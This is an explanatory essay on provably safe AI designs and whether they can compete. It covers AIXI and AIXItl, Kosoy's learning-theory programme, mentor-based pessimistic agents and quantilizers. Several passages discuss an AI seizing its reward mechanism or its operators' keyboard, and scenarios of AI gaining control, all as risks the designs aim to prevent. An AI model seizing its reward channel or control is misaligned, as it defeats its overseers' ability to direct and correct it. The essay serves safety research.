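# Can provably safe AI designs compete, and do impractical ideal algorithms matter for safety?

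## What a provably safe design is, and what it means to compete

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence, including AI more capable than the people who build it, from causing serious harm. Most developers of advanced AI train a system on data, test it, and correct the faults they find. Some safety researchers instead start with an *ideal algorithm*, an exactly specified procedure for choosing actions that may need impossible amounts of computing. They work out what they can prove about it and hope this leads to a machine they can prove is safe. A *provably safe design* is an AI design with a mathematical proof that it avoids a stated kind of harm under stated assumptions. The proved statement is the design's *guarantee*.

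*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this approach under the name "guaranteed safety by design". It lists several lines of work, such as turning what a trained system has learned into verified code and assembling large systems out of small verified parts. The main worry about such designs is that one can be proven safe and still lose to AI that other people build by other methods, because it runs too slowly, acts too cautiously or arrives too late.

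### What a safety proof contains

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three components of a provably safe design. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs change its surroundings, and it contains most of the assumptions. A safety specification states, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies the derivation, an inspectable certificate that the system meets the specification as long as the world behaves as the model describes.

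A proof about a household robot's software alone can cover only which commands the software issues for which camera images. Whether a command injures someone depends on stairs, wet floors and people, so a proof that the robot never injures anyone needs a model that includes them. It also needs a specification that defines "injure" and "cause" precisely enough to use in a proof.

The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system meets its specification on every input. A weaker one is a proved upper bound on the probability of a violation. If neither is feasible, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of that bound that converges as the verifier gets more computing power. Finding a proof is usually very hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check one, so people would have to trust the checker but not understand the AI.

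A guarantee, however strong, holds only relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a rule for choosing actions that has been proved safe over *n* steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand, even though the proof is still correct.

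The specification can also be wrong. Engineers routinely specify collision avoidance for robots, but it is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because the harm depends on facts about the listener and the world, and people disagree about edge cases. A measurable proxy for harm may track it well in ordinary use but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the proxy.

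Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a programme for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, compares this with computer security. Cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, but the proof doesn't protect a user who picks a birthday as the password, because it assumes a secret that is hard to guess. For AI, Kosoy expects that checking the assumptions will require physics, cognitive science and perhaps evolutionary biology. Kosoy still thinks a proof is worthwhile, because it reduces the question of whether a machine is safe to whether a set of written assumptions is true, whereas an informal argument has many steps, any of which may be wrong or rest on an unstated assumption. How much a proof helps in practice depends on how many of its assumptions people can check.

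### AIXI, an ideal of ability

The best-known ideal algorithm is AIXI, a model of a perfectly rational agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed from around 2000. Kosoy's programme starts from this model. On each turn, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward from its environment. It starts with no information about what kind of environment it is in, so its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could simulate.

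An agent's *prior* is the set of weights it gives its hypotheses before it sees any data. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and its prior favours simpler ones by halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. As observations come in, AIXI drops the programs that contradict them and rescales the weights of the rest. Suppose only two programs are left. In a 20-bit program, pressing a lever always gives one unit of reward. In a 23-bit program, the lever gives that reward ten times and then stops. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 8/9. Ten rewarded presses don't change that probability, because both programs predicted them, but the eleventh press rules out one of the programs.

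To choose an action, AIXI looks ahead through its possible actions and the environment's possible responses, up to a fixed horizon. It adds up the reward along each path, averages over the surviving programs by weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total. It alternates between maximising and averaging in order of time, because a later choice can depend on what the agent has seen by then. AIXI has no separate rule for exploration. It experiments when the information is likely to raise later reward, and stops when it is sure enough.

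Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter, explain in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments with the simplicity weights, though AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) adds that the definition is complete and essentially unique, whereas ordinary Bayesian statistics requires the user to choose a prior. This slightly overstates the difference, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of language may matter in practice. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not provide the plans for a modern engine.

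The optimality theorem describes AIXI's ability and does not guarantee its safety. AIXI's definition contains no term for people, harm or permission. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a system can maximise a human-supplied reward signal by seizing the mechanism that delivers it, and AIXI maximises reward with no limit on its means. Its goal also refers only to what it observes, so it cannot directly include a preference about how many people suffer from malaria, to use one of Kosoy's examples. A researcher who wants to build a safe agent from AIXI therefore has to change it, and the change may make it less capable.

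### The alignment tax

An AI system is *aligned* when it pursues what the people it serves intend. *Alignment Tax*, by markovial and Dakara, defines the *alignment tax* as what developers give up by making sure a system is aligned instead of building an unaligned one. This includes money, time, computing power and performance. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, came up with the idea, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularized the term.

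If there is no tax, the aligned system does everything the unaligned one does at the same cost, and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. If the tax is total, alignment removes all of the performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. markovial and Dakara expect the actual tax to fall in between. Christiano distinguishes two responses. Companies and governments can be willing to pay the tax, holding a system back until it is aligned. Researchers can also reduce the tax, by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align, until developers would accept what remains.

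In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike converts lost performance into the extra computing needed to make up for it. If an aligned model must produce two answers each time and keep the better one to match its unaligned rival, it uses twice the computing, so the tax is 100 per cent. The tax can be negative when alignment training makes a model more useful.

The acceptable tax depends on how the system is used. Leike suggests that 10 per cent could be prohibitive in a market where customers switch supplier easily. He also considers AI systems that do alignment research, which don't have to compete for customers. If their work would cost 1 per cent of the budget for a new model before tax, a tax of 1,000 per cent would raise that to 11 per cent, which a developer might well pay. A safe design is therefore *competitive* when it is close enough to the best unsafe alternative in cost,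 speed and ability that developers would use it for the job.

A safe design has to compete because a safe system that nobody uses does little to reduce the danger from other AI, unless the knowledge behind it helps in some other way. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, gives the example of doing nothing, which carries no risk of directly causing a catastrophe but leaves the world as exposed as before to everyone else's AI.

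### Four ways to lose

A safe design can cost more to build, cost more to run, do less, or arrive later. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, groups these under performance, cost and date, with building and running both counted as cost. It helps to separate those two for ideal algorithms, since AIXI can be defined in one line but nobody can run it. The cost of formal verification tends to come before the system is in use, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe a very high burden of specialised labour even for fairly simple properties of software.

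The method of proof can make a system less capable. The Singapore document notes that a physicist could typically program a rocket-steering algorithm she had discovered, but not the precise image processing she uses to recognise her mother. An AI limited to what it can write out as verified code would lose abilities of the second kind.

The same safe design could win one kind of contest and lose another, because the importance of timing, cost and performance varies. Kokotajlo imagines one project's AI starting to improve so fast that the project gains control. A rival system with twice the capability at half the price would lose if it took 100 days longer to build. In another of his scenarios, AI agents take over more and more of the world economy across several decades. The date a design is finished then hardly matters, and the designs with the best combination of cost and performance shape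 the outcome. He also describes a long struggle between political factions, in which the quality of each side's AI advisers matters far more than their price.

Hubinger divides competitiveness into two kinds. *Training competitiveness* means that a team with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing its whole lead. This covers delay as well as the cost of building, because a lead is partly a matter of time. *Performance competitiveness* means that the finished system would do the work that people want advanced AI to do. In the discussion under *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Christiano instead treated performance and cost as a single measure, because one can usually be traded for the other. That is sensible for systems that improve with more computing, but it helps less with an algorithm that no finite computer can run, or with an agent whose safety rule forbids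 the useful action however long the agent computes.

### Christiano's standard

Christiano proposed a stricter test in an online exchange with the computer engineer Wei Dai. He wants a general recipe for taking the hardware, class of models and training algorithms from a research programme that might produce powerful AI, and using them to build a benign AI. That AI should be able to compete with whatever the programme itself would have produced. An AI is "benign" in this sense if it is not actively working towards something bad, though it may still do damage through incompetence. Ideally, the extra effort this takes should grow more slowly than the effort that goes into the programme. He had first asked for a fixed amount of extra work, whatever the programme's size, but withdrew that as too strong.

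If the extra cost rose with the square root of the programme's cost, the tax would shrink as systems became more expensive and, presumably, more dangerous. A programme costing 100 units would need 10 more, a tax of 10 per cent, while one costing 10,000 units would need 100 more, a tax of 1 per cent.

Christiano expected such recipes to exist for some research programmes and not for others. He thought a demonstrated failure would also be useful, because it could help persuade people to handle that programme with care. Wei Dai objected that recipes for two techniques might not give a recipe for the two combined, so a meaningful claim would have to treat the whole world's research as one programme. Christiano agreed that some combinations would raise new problems, and proposed to take them one at a time, guided by guesses about what developers would deploy. The test is an awkward fit for a design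 built on new foundations, because such a design does not convert existing products and has to match them on its own merits.

That difference underlies the choice between two styles of research. *Theory-first research* seeks a mathematical account of agents and safety before engineering a system, or apart from it. Kosoy supports it, arguing that experiments alone give little confidence about new scales and algorithms, and that an AI with some aspect of agency nobody understands is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target. *Prosaic alignment* aims to make AI safe when developers build it with methods like today's and without a new theory of intelligence. Christiano argues that such AI may well come first, that researchers can already describe roughly what it would look like, and that much of the work should carry over even if something else comes first. Kokotajlo reduces the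 argument to timing, saying that researchers should work on prosaic alignment in case only prosaic AI arrives in time. Hubinger's survey covers only proposals that use machine learning, not work on new foundations. The two styles can overlap. The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues does not prescribe how developers build the AI at its centre, which could be an ordinary neural network that nobody can interpret, provided the verifier can establish that the network, or each of its outputs, meets the specification.

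## Proofs about computation: why the ideal algorithms cannot be run

An ideal algorithm can fail to compete because it needs too much computation. AIXI is the extreme case, since no computer can run it exactly. A bounded version is possible in principle but would need far more computation than is practical. Other proofs concern how much time and experience any general learner needs, so they apply to unsafe AI as well.

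### Why AIXI is uncomputable

Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program, and to find out what it predicts, AIXI has to run it and wait for the output. Some programs produce output at once, others take a billion steps, and others run forever without producing any. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine in advance whether a program will finish.

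The proof starts by assuming that there is a checker that always gives the right answer. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, loops forever if the checker predicts that it will finish, and finishes if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy distinguishes this problem from that of having too many hypotheses. Efficient algorithms can sometimes find the right answer in an enormous set of possibilities by using its structure. With AIXI, even a single hypothesis can take unlimited computing, and nobody can filter out such hypotheses beforehand.

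A computer can still approximate AIXI's choice. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a procedure that keeps all the programs running and revises its answer as their outputs arrive. Suppose that after a million steps the left button looks better than the right one. A program that has produced nothing so far may still finish and predict a large reward for the right button. The procedure eventually settles on AIXI's action, but nobody can tell whether it has settled yet. Hutter considers the convergence too slow for direct practical use.

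Hutter deliberately separated the amount of data an agent needs from the amount of computing, and he calls AIXI optimal only in its use of data. His example is the RSA cipher, which is secure because finding the two prime factors of a very large number takes so long. A program that factors the number and then decrypts the message is short, so AIXI gives it a high weight and needs very little evidence to learn it, but running the program would take far longer than anyone could wait.

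### AIXItl, the bounded version

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) introduced *AIXItl*, a version of AIXI that a computer could run. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits and lets each one run for at most *t* steps per decision. Ideally, an agent would use only *t* steps and do at least as well as every other program with the same time limit. Hutter thinks such an agent may not exist, so he settled for one that needs *t* steps multiplied by a constant of about 2ˡ, because there are roughly that many programs to try.

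Restricting AIXI's hypotheses to short, fast programs isn't enough, because the agent would still have to look ahead through every sequence of actions and responses, and the theory would only show that it matches other agents that plan by brute force. Hutter points out that a brute-force chess program is a very poor player at any reasonable speed. AIXItl therefore searches through complete decision-making programs, which can use any planning method that fits within the limits on length and running time. Each program reads the history so far and outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow.

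AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimated reward. A bad program could get its action chosen by printing a huge number, so AIXItl admits a program only if there is a proof that its estimates never exceed its true expected reward under AIXI's prior. It searches for these proofs once, before its first decision, by generating every string of symbols of a chosen length and checking which ones are valid proofs. At each turn, it then runs every admitted program, sets the estimate to zero for any that has not finished after *t* steps, and takes the action with the highest estimate among the rest.

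Hutter proves that the winning estimate is always at least as high as that of any admissible program within the limits. Each decision takes on the order of *t* × 2ˡ steps. If *l* is 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, and *t* is 10⁹ steps, there are about 1.27 × 10³⁰ programs to try, and each decision takes about 1.3 × 10³⁹ steps.

For comparison, the research institute Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 in September 2026 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost $490 million and took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. If one step counts as one operation, a single AIXItl decision needs about 2.5 trillion times as much computing as that run. A developer who could repeat the run every month would need more than 200 billion years to compute the decision. Even if an undisclosed run were a thousand times larger than Grok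 4's, the decision would still need about 2.5 billion times as much computing, and each extra bit of program length doubles the amount required.

The initial search for proofs takes even longer, on the order of *p*² × 2ᵖ steps for proofs of length *p* bits. For proofs of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, this is roughly 10³⁰⁷ steps, and a useful proof about a useful program would be much longer.

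The guarantee also leaves out programs that make excellent decisions but have no short proof that their estimates are sound, because AIXItl ignores them. Since AIXItl can switch programs at every turn, a program may have to continue a strategy that another one began. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through.

Hutter expected a direct implementation of AIXItl to work, at best, in toy environments. His method for removing the factor 2ˡ added an even larger fixed amount of computation. Researchers have since built working approximations of AIXI by restricting its hypotheses much more severely. Hutter argued that the theory had reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions". That is an achievement for a definition of intelligence, but it gives competing developers little help, because what they can build depends on answering those questions.

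### What a learner can learn efficiently

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers what remains possible with realistic amounts of computing. Limiting the resources of AIXI's hypotheses typically gives an agent that is computable but still far too slow. But theorists have proved that efficient learning is possible for some much narrower classes of environment.

The basic example is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a mathematical environment with a fixed list of states. The agent always knows which state it is in. That state and the agent's action determine the reward and the probability of each next state, and earlier events make no difference. A cleaning robot might have 20 states, one for each combination of room and battery level, and four actions.

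If each action always has the same outcome in a given state, there are 20⁸⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁴, possible sets of outcomes for the robot's 80 combinations of state and action. The robot can move around, try each combination once and record what happens, without considering every possible set. If the outcomes are partly random, it has to repeat the trials, but the work still grows at a moderate rate as the number of states increases. Theorists have similar results for some richer classes, including environments that depend linearly on a list of features.

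Kosoy finds these classes inadequate as models of the world. They usually don't favour simple hypotheses, and they can't express sophisticated ones. The number of states also grows too fast. A room with 100 light switches has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible states, so a robot that had to visit them all would never finish. The proofs also require that the agent can always get from any state to any other.

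### Traps

A *trap* is a situation that the agent cannot undo after trying the wrong action. Kosoy's example is jumping off a cliff. Dealing with other people can also create traps, because they remember what the agent has done.

Theorists usually judge a learner by its *regret*, the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the true environment from the start. Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers, and its first pull is final. In one possible world, the left lever gives one unit of reward per turn forever and the right lever gives nothing. In the other, the rewards are swapped. A learner that pulls the left lever gets all the available reward in the first world and none in the second. A learner that tosses a coin loses half the reward on average in both. No learner can be guaranteed low regret in both worlds, and more computation doesn't help, because the agent gets no evidence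 before it chooses.

The agent could aim for the highest expected reward under its prior instead of trying to do well in every possible world. Kosoy states that if the environment may contain traps, even approximating the best policy by this standard is *NP-hard*. This holds even when the agent has only a few hypotheses, each a small environment without randomness. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every case of such a problem, though nobody has proved it.

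Even a few simple hypotheses can make an ideal algorithm hard to run. Suppose a machine has 50 switches, which an engineer sets one at a time, in a fixed order, and cannot change afterwards. The machine contains one of 200 possible starters, all equally likely. Each starter is connected to three switches and fires as soon as any one of them is set to the right position. For example, one starter might fire if switch 3 is on, switch 17 is off or switch 40 is on. If the machine has not started after the last switch is set, it burns out permanently.

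If the engineer knew which starter was inside, setting one switch correctly would be enough. Otherwise, the best plan is the combination of settings that would fire the most of the 200 starters, and there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. Finding the best combination is a version of maximum satisfiability, a standard NP-hard problem. Random settings fire seven-eighths of the starters on average, but Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee noticeably more than that, even when some combination would fire them all.

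A reset button would make the puzzle trivial. The engineer would turn all the switches on and, if nothing happened, reset the machine and turn them all off. Every starter fires on one of those two attempts. The puzzle is hard only because the engineer doesn't know the starter and can't undo a failed trial.

If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no fast method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem, but good approximations may still exist. Kosoy lists approximation as an open line of research, along with the question of whether planning with traps is even harder than the problems in NP. Another idea is to let the agent run programs of its own choosing and learn from their outputs. Running a program rarely does irreversible harm, so the agent could learn about computations by trial and error, then use that knowledge to plan in a world where trial and error is dangerous. Other researchers avoid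 traps by having the agent ask a human for help.

### The password game

Removing the traps does not make every environment easy to learn. Kosoy shows this with a game in which the agent types binary digits into a terminal. If it enters the correct password, it reaches a state that gives a reward for as long as it stays there. If any digit is wrong, the terminal returns to the start after the last digit, without indicating which digit was wrong. The agent can try again any number of times.

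A password of 30 binary digits has 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possible values. If they are all equally likely, an agent that tries them in turn needs about 537 million attempts on average. At 30 digits per attempt, that is about 16 billion keypresses, or roughly 510 years at one per second. An agent that already knew the password would need 30 keypresses. If the reward is one unit per keypress, the guessing agent's expected regret is about 16 billion units.

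By the usual measures this environment is simple. Describing it takes only about 30 bits for the password, plus a fixed amount for the rules. Someone who knows the password can get from any state to any other in at most 59 keypresses. Kosoy had hoped for a limit on regret that grew moderately with these two quantities, because they seem to measure how much there is to learn and how long it takes to move around. The password game rules this out, because doubling the password to 60 digits roughly doubles both quantities but raises the number of possible passwords to about 10¹⁸.

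As with the two levers, more computing power would not solve this problem. An agent with an infinitely fast computer would still have to type in its guesses. Kosoy therefore attributes the problem to the form of guarantee that theorists usually ask for, not to the agent. If the terminal accepted or rejected each digit immediately, the agent could find the same password in at most 60 keypresses, so the difficulty depends heavily on whether the environment gives partial feedback.

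### Who bears the hardness

Many of these results apply to unsafe designs as well as safe ones, so they are not a reason to expect safe designs to lose. A company that ignores safety has no better way to guess a random password than a careful company does, and its AI has no fast method for choosing the best plan when some actions lead to traps. Its AI can act on a rough approximation and risk a disaster, but a safe design can also use approximations if its proof allows for the error.

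A developer who wants a proven guarantee for every environment in some class has to deal with the worst one, however unlikely it is, whereas one who relies on testing has to deal only with the environments that come up. If the class contains traps or long passwords, the developer who wants a proof must narrow the class, weaken the guarantee or accept a very slow algorithm.

A bounded agent also faces what Kosoy calls *nonrealizability*, which means that the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. An agent can normally use only hypotheses that it has enough computing power to simulate, but the real world contains other computers and people, some as complex as the agent. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice in the same way, the simulations never end. Many theorems about learning assume that one hypothesis is exactly right, so they do not apply to such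 an agent. This does not affect a rival AI built without a theorem, but the safe design loses the guarantee that justified the extra resources it needs, unless someone can prove a version without the assumption.

### Neural networks and the worst case

Worst-case theorems are also a poor guide to what works in practice. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. Kosoy told Petillo about theorems showing that this must fail for arbitrary data, even if the data contain no errors and some setting of those numbers would make the network exactly right. No other algorithm would do better, because the problem is intractable.

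For example, a network with a cipher's key built in could decrypt messages perfectly, but learning to do so from examples would amount to breaking the cipher. Yet networks do learn to handle text, images and sound, so Kosoy concludes that real data must have some general property that makes learning feasible. The property may be that the world consists of parts, and that processes on different scales of space or time are largely independent. Nobody has a mathematical description of it that covers the networks in use.

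NP-hardness alone therefore doesn't prove that a safe design would be too slow to use. A critic would also have to show that the environments a safe AI is likely to meet are hard. But a designer can't base a proof on the property of the world that makes these problems easier until someone can state what it is.

### The frugal universal prior

Kosoy hopes to solve this with a *frugal universal prior*, a set of hypotheses and weights that would be broad enough for the real world but still allow efficient learning. It would have to meet four requirements:

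- Simpler hypotheses get more weight.
- The hypotheses include sophisticated models of the real world.
- For each hypothesis, a computer can find a nearly optimal policy in a time that grows only polynomially with the length of the hypothesis and of the agent's history.
- If there are no traps, an efficient learning algorithm has a good limit on its regret.

AIXI's prior meets the first two requirements and fails the third. Small MDPs meet the third and fourth but not the second, and usually not the first.

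Kosoy's approach replaces AIXI's programs with a more restrictive language that describes an environment in terms of its parts. For example, if the 100 light switches don't affect one another, the agent can treat them as 100 problems with two states each instead of one problem with 10³⁰ states. The language should make this kind of structure easy to express and be unable to express computations that run forever.

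The 2023 status report described three candidate languages. *Compositional polytope-MDPs*, the candidate with the clearest result, build large environments by placing independent parts side by side and arranging processes in a hierarchy of timescales. A computer can find the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the environment's description, which satisfies the third requirement. Kosoy still listed regret bounds as future work, and the language may need more operations before it can describe realistic environments. *String machines*, which build simple computing devices out of diagrams, can express any program in their most general form, so they have the same problem as AIXI. Kosoy knew natural ways to restrict them but not exactly what the restricted versions could express. The third candidate, *infra-Bayesian logic*, combines logic with probability, but technical difficulties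 had prevented a complete definition.

The posts that Kosoy had listed on LessWrong by May 2026 do not include a frugal universal prior. The list announces three papers since the status report. One, from May 2024, is about *bandits*, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. The other two, from April and June 2025, are about infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory and ambiguous online learning. The bandit paper and the April 2025 paper belong to infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's theory of agents whose world is too complex for them to simulate. That work addresses nonrealizability, which a bounded agent must overcome in any case, but it does not supply the missing language. In *Theoretical research of inductive reasoning building on LTA*, an undated funding application on Manifund, someone else proposes to continue the work on languages. The applicant wants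 to find a more useful measure of a hypothesis's simplicity than the length of the shortest program for it, which no algorithm can compute in general.

Kosoy also thinks it plausible that deep learning already learns efficiently with something like a frugal universal prior. If so, a general and efficient learner already exists, but we lack the mathematics to explain it. Kosoy gives this research lower priority because many academics already work on it and because a breakthrough could make AI much more capable. For now, a developer building a theory-first agent must either restrict it to environments narrow enough for the existing proofs or use neural networks whose success the proofs do not explain.

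## Proofs about safety: what a guarantee costs

Unlimited computing power would make it possible to run AIXI, but wouldn't make it safe. To prove that an agent avoids harm, a designer has to add a rule that keeps it from taking some actions, and that rule can make the agent slower or less capable however much computing power it has. Theorists have proved safety theorems for rules that make an agent leave doubtful decisions to a person, choose at random among good actions instead of taking the best one, or submit its actions to a predictor that blocks those that might be dangerous.

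### Why a learner needs help

An agent acting alone cannot safely choose between two levers if one is a trap and the first pull is final. Even if it picks at random, it has at least a 50 per cent chance of choosing the trap in one of the two possible worlds.

Most guarantees for learning agents avoid the problem by assuming that the world has no traps, or that it resets after each episode, as a game does. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that algorithms whose guarantees assume resets, if they work for a broad class of worlds, eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. A developer can accept that in a simulation but not in a spacecraft or an operating theatre.

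The missing information has to come from outside the agent. With the two levers, the agent only needs to let an adviser who never enters traps choose.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an ideal agent that gets this kind of help from a mentor, who could be a person. The agent's hypotheses about the world can be as broad as AIXI's. It also has hypotheses about how the mentor acts. On each turn, it does the following:

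1. It updates the weights of all its hypotheses in light of what it has observed.
2. It collects the most probable world-models, in order, until their weights add up to more than a fixed fraction β, such as 99 per cent.
3. It works out the expected reward of each plan in the worst of these world-models, and picks the plan whose worst case is best.
4. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their weights, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the mentor would beat the agent's worst case by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

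The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before, such as the release of a toxin. It applies to any event that a computer could recognise, within some limit on time and memory, from the record of what the agent has seen and done. The probability that the agent ever causes such an event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/(*cw*), where *w* is the weight that the agent initially gives to the true world and *c* depends on the event. The designers don't have to define the event or even think of it.

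The proof uses an imaginary twin of the true world that behaves identically until the event happens, then never gives reward again. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart before the event, so the twin's weight is always the same fraction *c* of the true world's weight. If β is close enough to 1, the agent's set of world-models always includes the twin. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent picks another plan or turns to the mentor.

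The theorem assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true world and how the mentor really acts, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. With unlimited computing, the first assumption is mild, because the agent could consider every computable world. The theorem does not stop the mentor from causing the event, so it prevents a catastrophe only if the mentor would not cause one.

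The required pessimism can be extreme. If *w* is 1 in 1,000 and *c* is 1 in 100, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires a β within one ten-millionth of 1. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor make every decision at first would raise *w*. But it would not raise *c*, because the evidence fits both worlds equally well. Under a prior like AIXI's, an event that takes 100 extra bits to describe has a *c* of about 10⁻³⁰. Even if *w* were 1, β would have to be within about 10⁻³² of 1 for the same limit on risk.

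Such an agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. The first cure for a disease is also an unprecedented event, and it also has a twin world in which all reward stops afterwards. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave that first step to the mentor, so the cure will go undiscovered if the mentor never takes it. This is a serious drawback for developers who want AI to make discoveries. There is also some experimental evidence against extreme pessimism. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study by Chris Gaskett, which found that agents did themselves more harm than good by always planning for the worst outcome.

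Cohen and Hutter prove that a pessimistic agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds its mentor's, and that its probability of asking for help falls towards zero. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

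The argument for larger gains is informal. A 99 per cent pessimistic agent should act on any pattern it is at least 99 per cent sure is real, and Cohen and Hutter suspect that people very often overlook such patterns. They don't expect a much stronger theorem soon. The only stronger performance result for agents in general worlds is that some agents eventually do as well as possible, and Cohen and Hutter showed in other work that such agents cannot behave safely.

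Pessimism might also discourage an agent from seizing the source of its reward. The agent may be unable to tell from its observations whether its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are or only on the number someone types at a keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a reason to take over the keyboard to find out. If a pessimistic agent considers both possibilities, it sees that taking over the keyboard would bring little reward if the reward depends on satisfaction. Cohen and Hutter don't claim to have settled the matter.

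### What asking for help costs

Cohen and Hutter's theorems set no deadline for the agent to catch up with its mentor, and a falling probability of asking doesn't limit the total number of questions. If the probability were one divided by the square root of the turn number, for instance, the agent would ask its mentor about 2,000 questions in the first million turns and 63,000 in the first billion.

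Kosoy's delegative agent has a limit on how many questions it asks, but only for much simpler worlds. Each world is a Markov decision process, and the agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about both the world and the adviser. At regular intervals, it draws a hypothesis at random, according to its current weight, and follows the best policy for it. The agent discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it lets the adviser act and learns from the result.

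The adviser must never enter a trap, and must take one of the best long-term actions with at least some small probability in every situation. Beyond that, the adviser can be mediocre. In a world without traps, an adviser who acts at random would be good enough, and the agent would learn to perform far better than the adviser. But the agent never takes an action unless it thinks the adviser might take it too.

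When the planning horizon becomes 16 times longer, the limit on the number of questions only doubles, and the share of reward that the agent can lose halves. But both limits start high. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and ten actions, and the adviser takes the best action at least a tenth of the time. Even if recoverable mistakes lose almost no reward and a constant that Kosoy leaves unspecified is 1, the theorem limits the loss to a tenth of the reward only when the horizon is about 460 billion steps. At that horizon, the limit is 4.6 million questions, with up to a 20 per cent chance that the agent asks more. At a minute each, those questions would take a person about 38 years of full-time work.

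That would be only one question for every 100,000 actions, and the agent would probably ask far fewer, since a few answers are often enough to distinguish ten hypotheses. The calculation shows how weak the guarantee is at realistic scales, but it is a poor guide to how the algorithm would perform. Cohen and co-authors have since tried a related idea on language models.

The assumption about the adviser may be harder to satisfy than the demand for time. An adviser who acts sensibly in familiar situations may not do so in one the agent has created, such as a half-built nuclear reactor whose design the adviser doesn't understand. Cohen and Hutter raise a similar problem for systems in which a person watches an agent and steps in when necessary. The person might never cause a complicated disaster but might not recognise one as it develops. In their own design, safety comes mainly from the agent's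 pessimism, and the mentor sets a minimum level of ability for the agent.

### Quantilizers

Another way to limit an agent is to make it optimise less. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces the *quantilizer*, a design by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there. It starts from a trusted distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, for example how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction *q*, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its original probability.

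A person trading shares might crash the market once in a million trades. An agent that maximises profit would crash it every time if that were the most profitable action. A quantilizer with a *q* of 1 per cent discards 99 per cent of the distribution, which makes each remaining action 100 times as likely as before. The probability of a crash is therefore at most 1 in 10,000.

The same reasoning applies to any kind of harm. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times as large. This holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful and the utility function ignores harm. It requires only that the trusted distribution carries little risk and that nobody offsets harm in one case against benefit in another. Taylor proved that the quantilizer is optimal among methods that keep expected harm within this bound.

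*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick will probably be good, even if no one inspects any of the apples. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

The risk adds up over repeated use. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per choice, the chance of at least one crash in 1,000 independent choices is up to 9.5 per cent. A smaller *q* gives better actions but raises the limit on harm. The following table assumes the same one-in-a-million risk and a bell curve for the quality of the trusted actions. It gives quality in standard deviations above the average trusted action.

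| Fraction kept (*q*) | Average quality | Most harm per choice | Most harm in 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 4.0 | 1 in 100 | over 99.9% |

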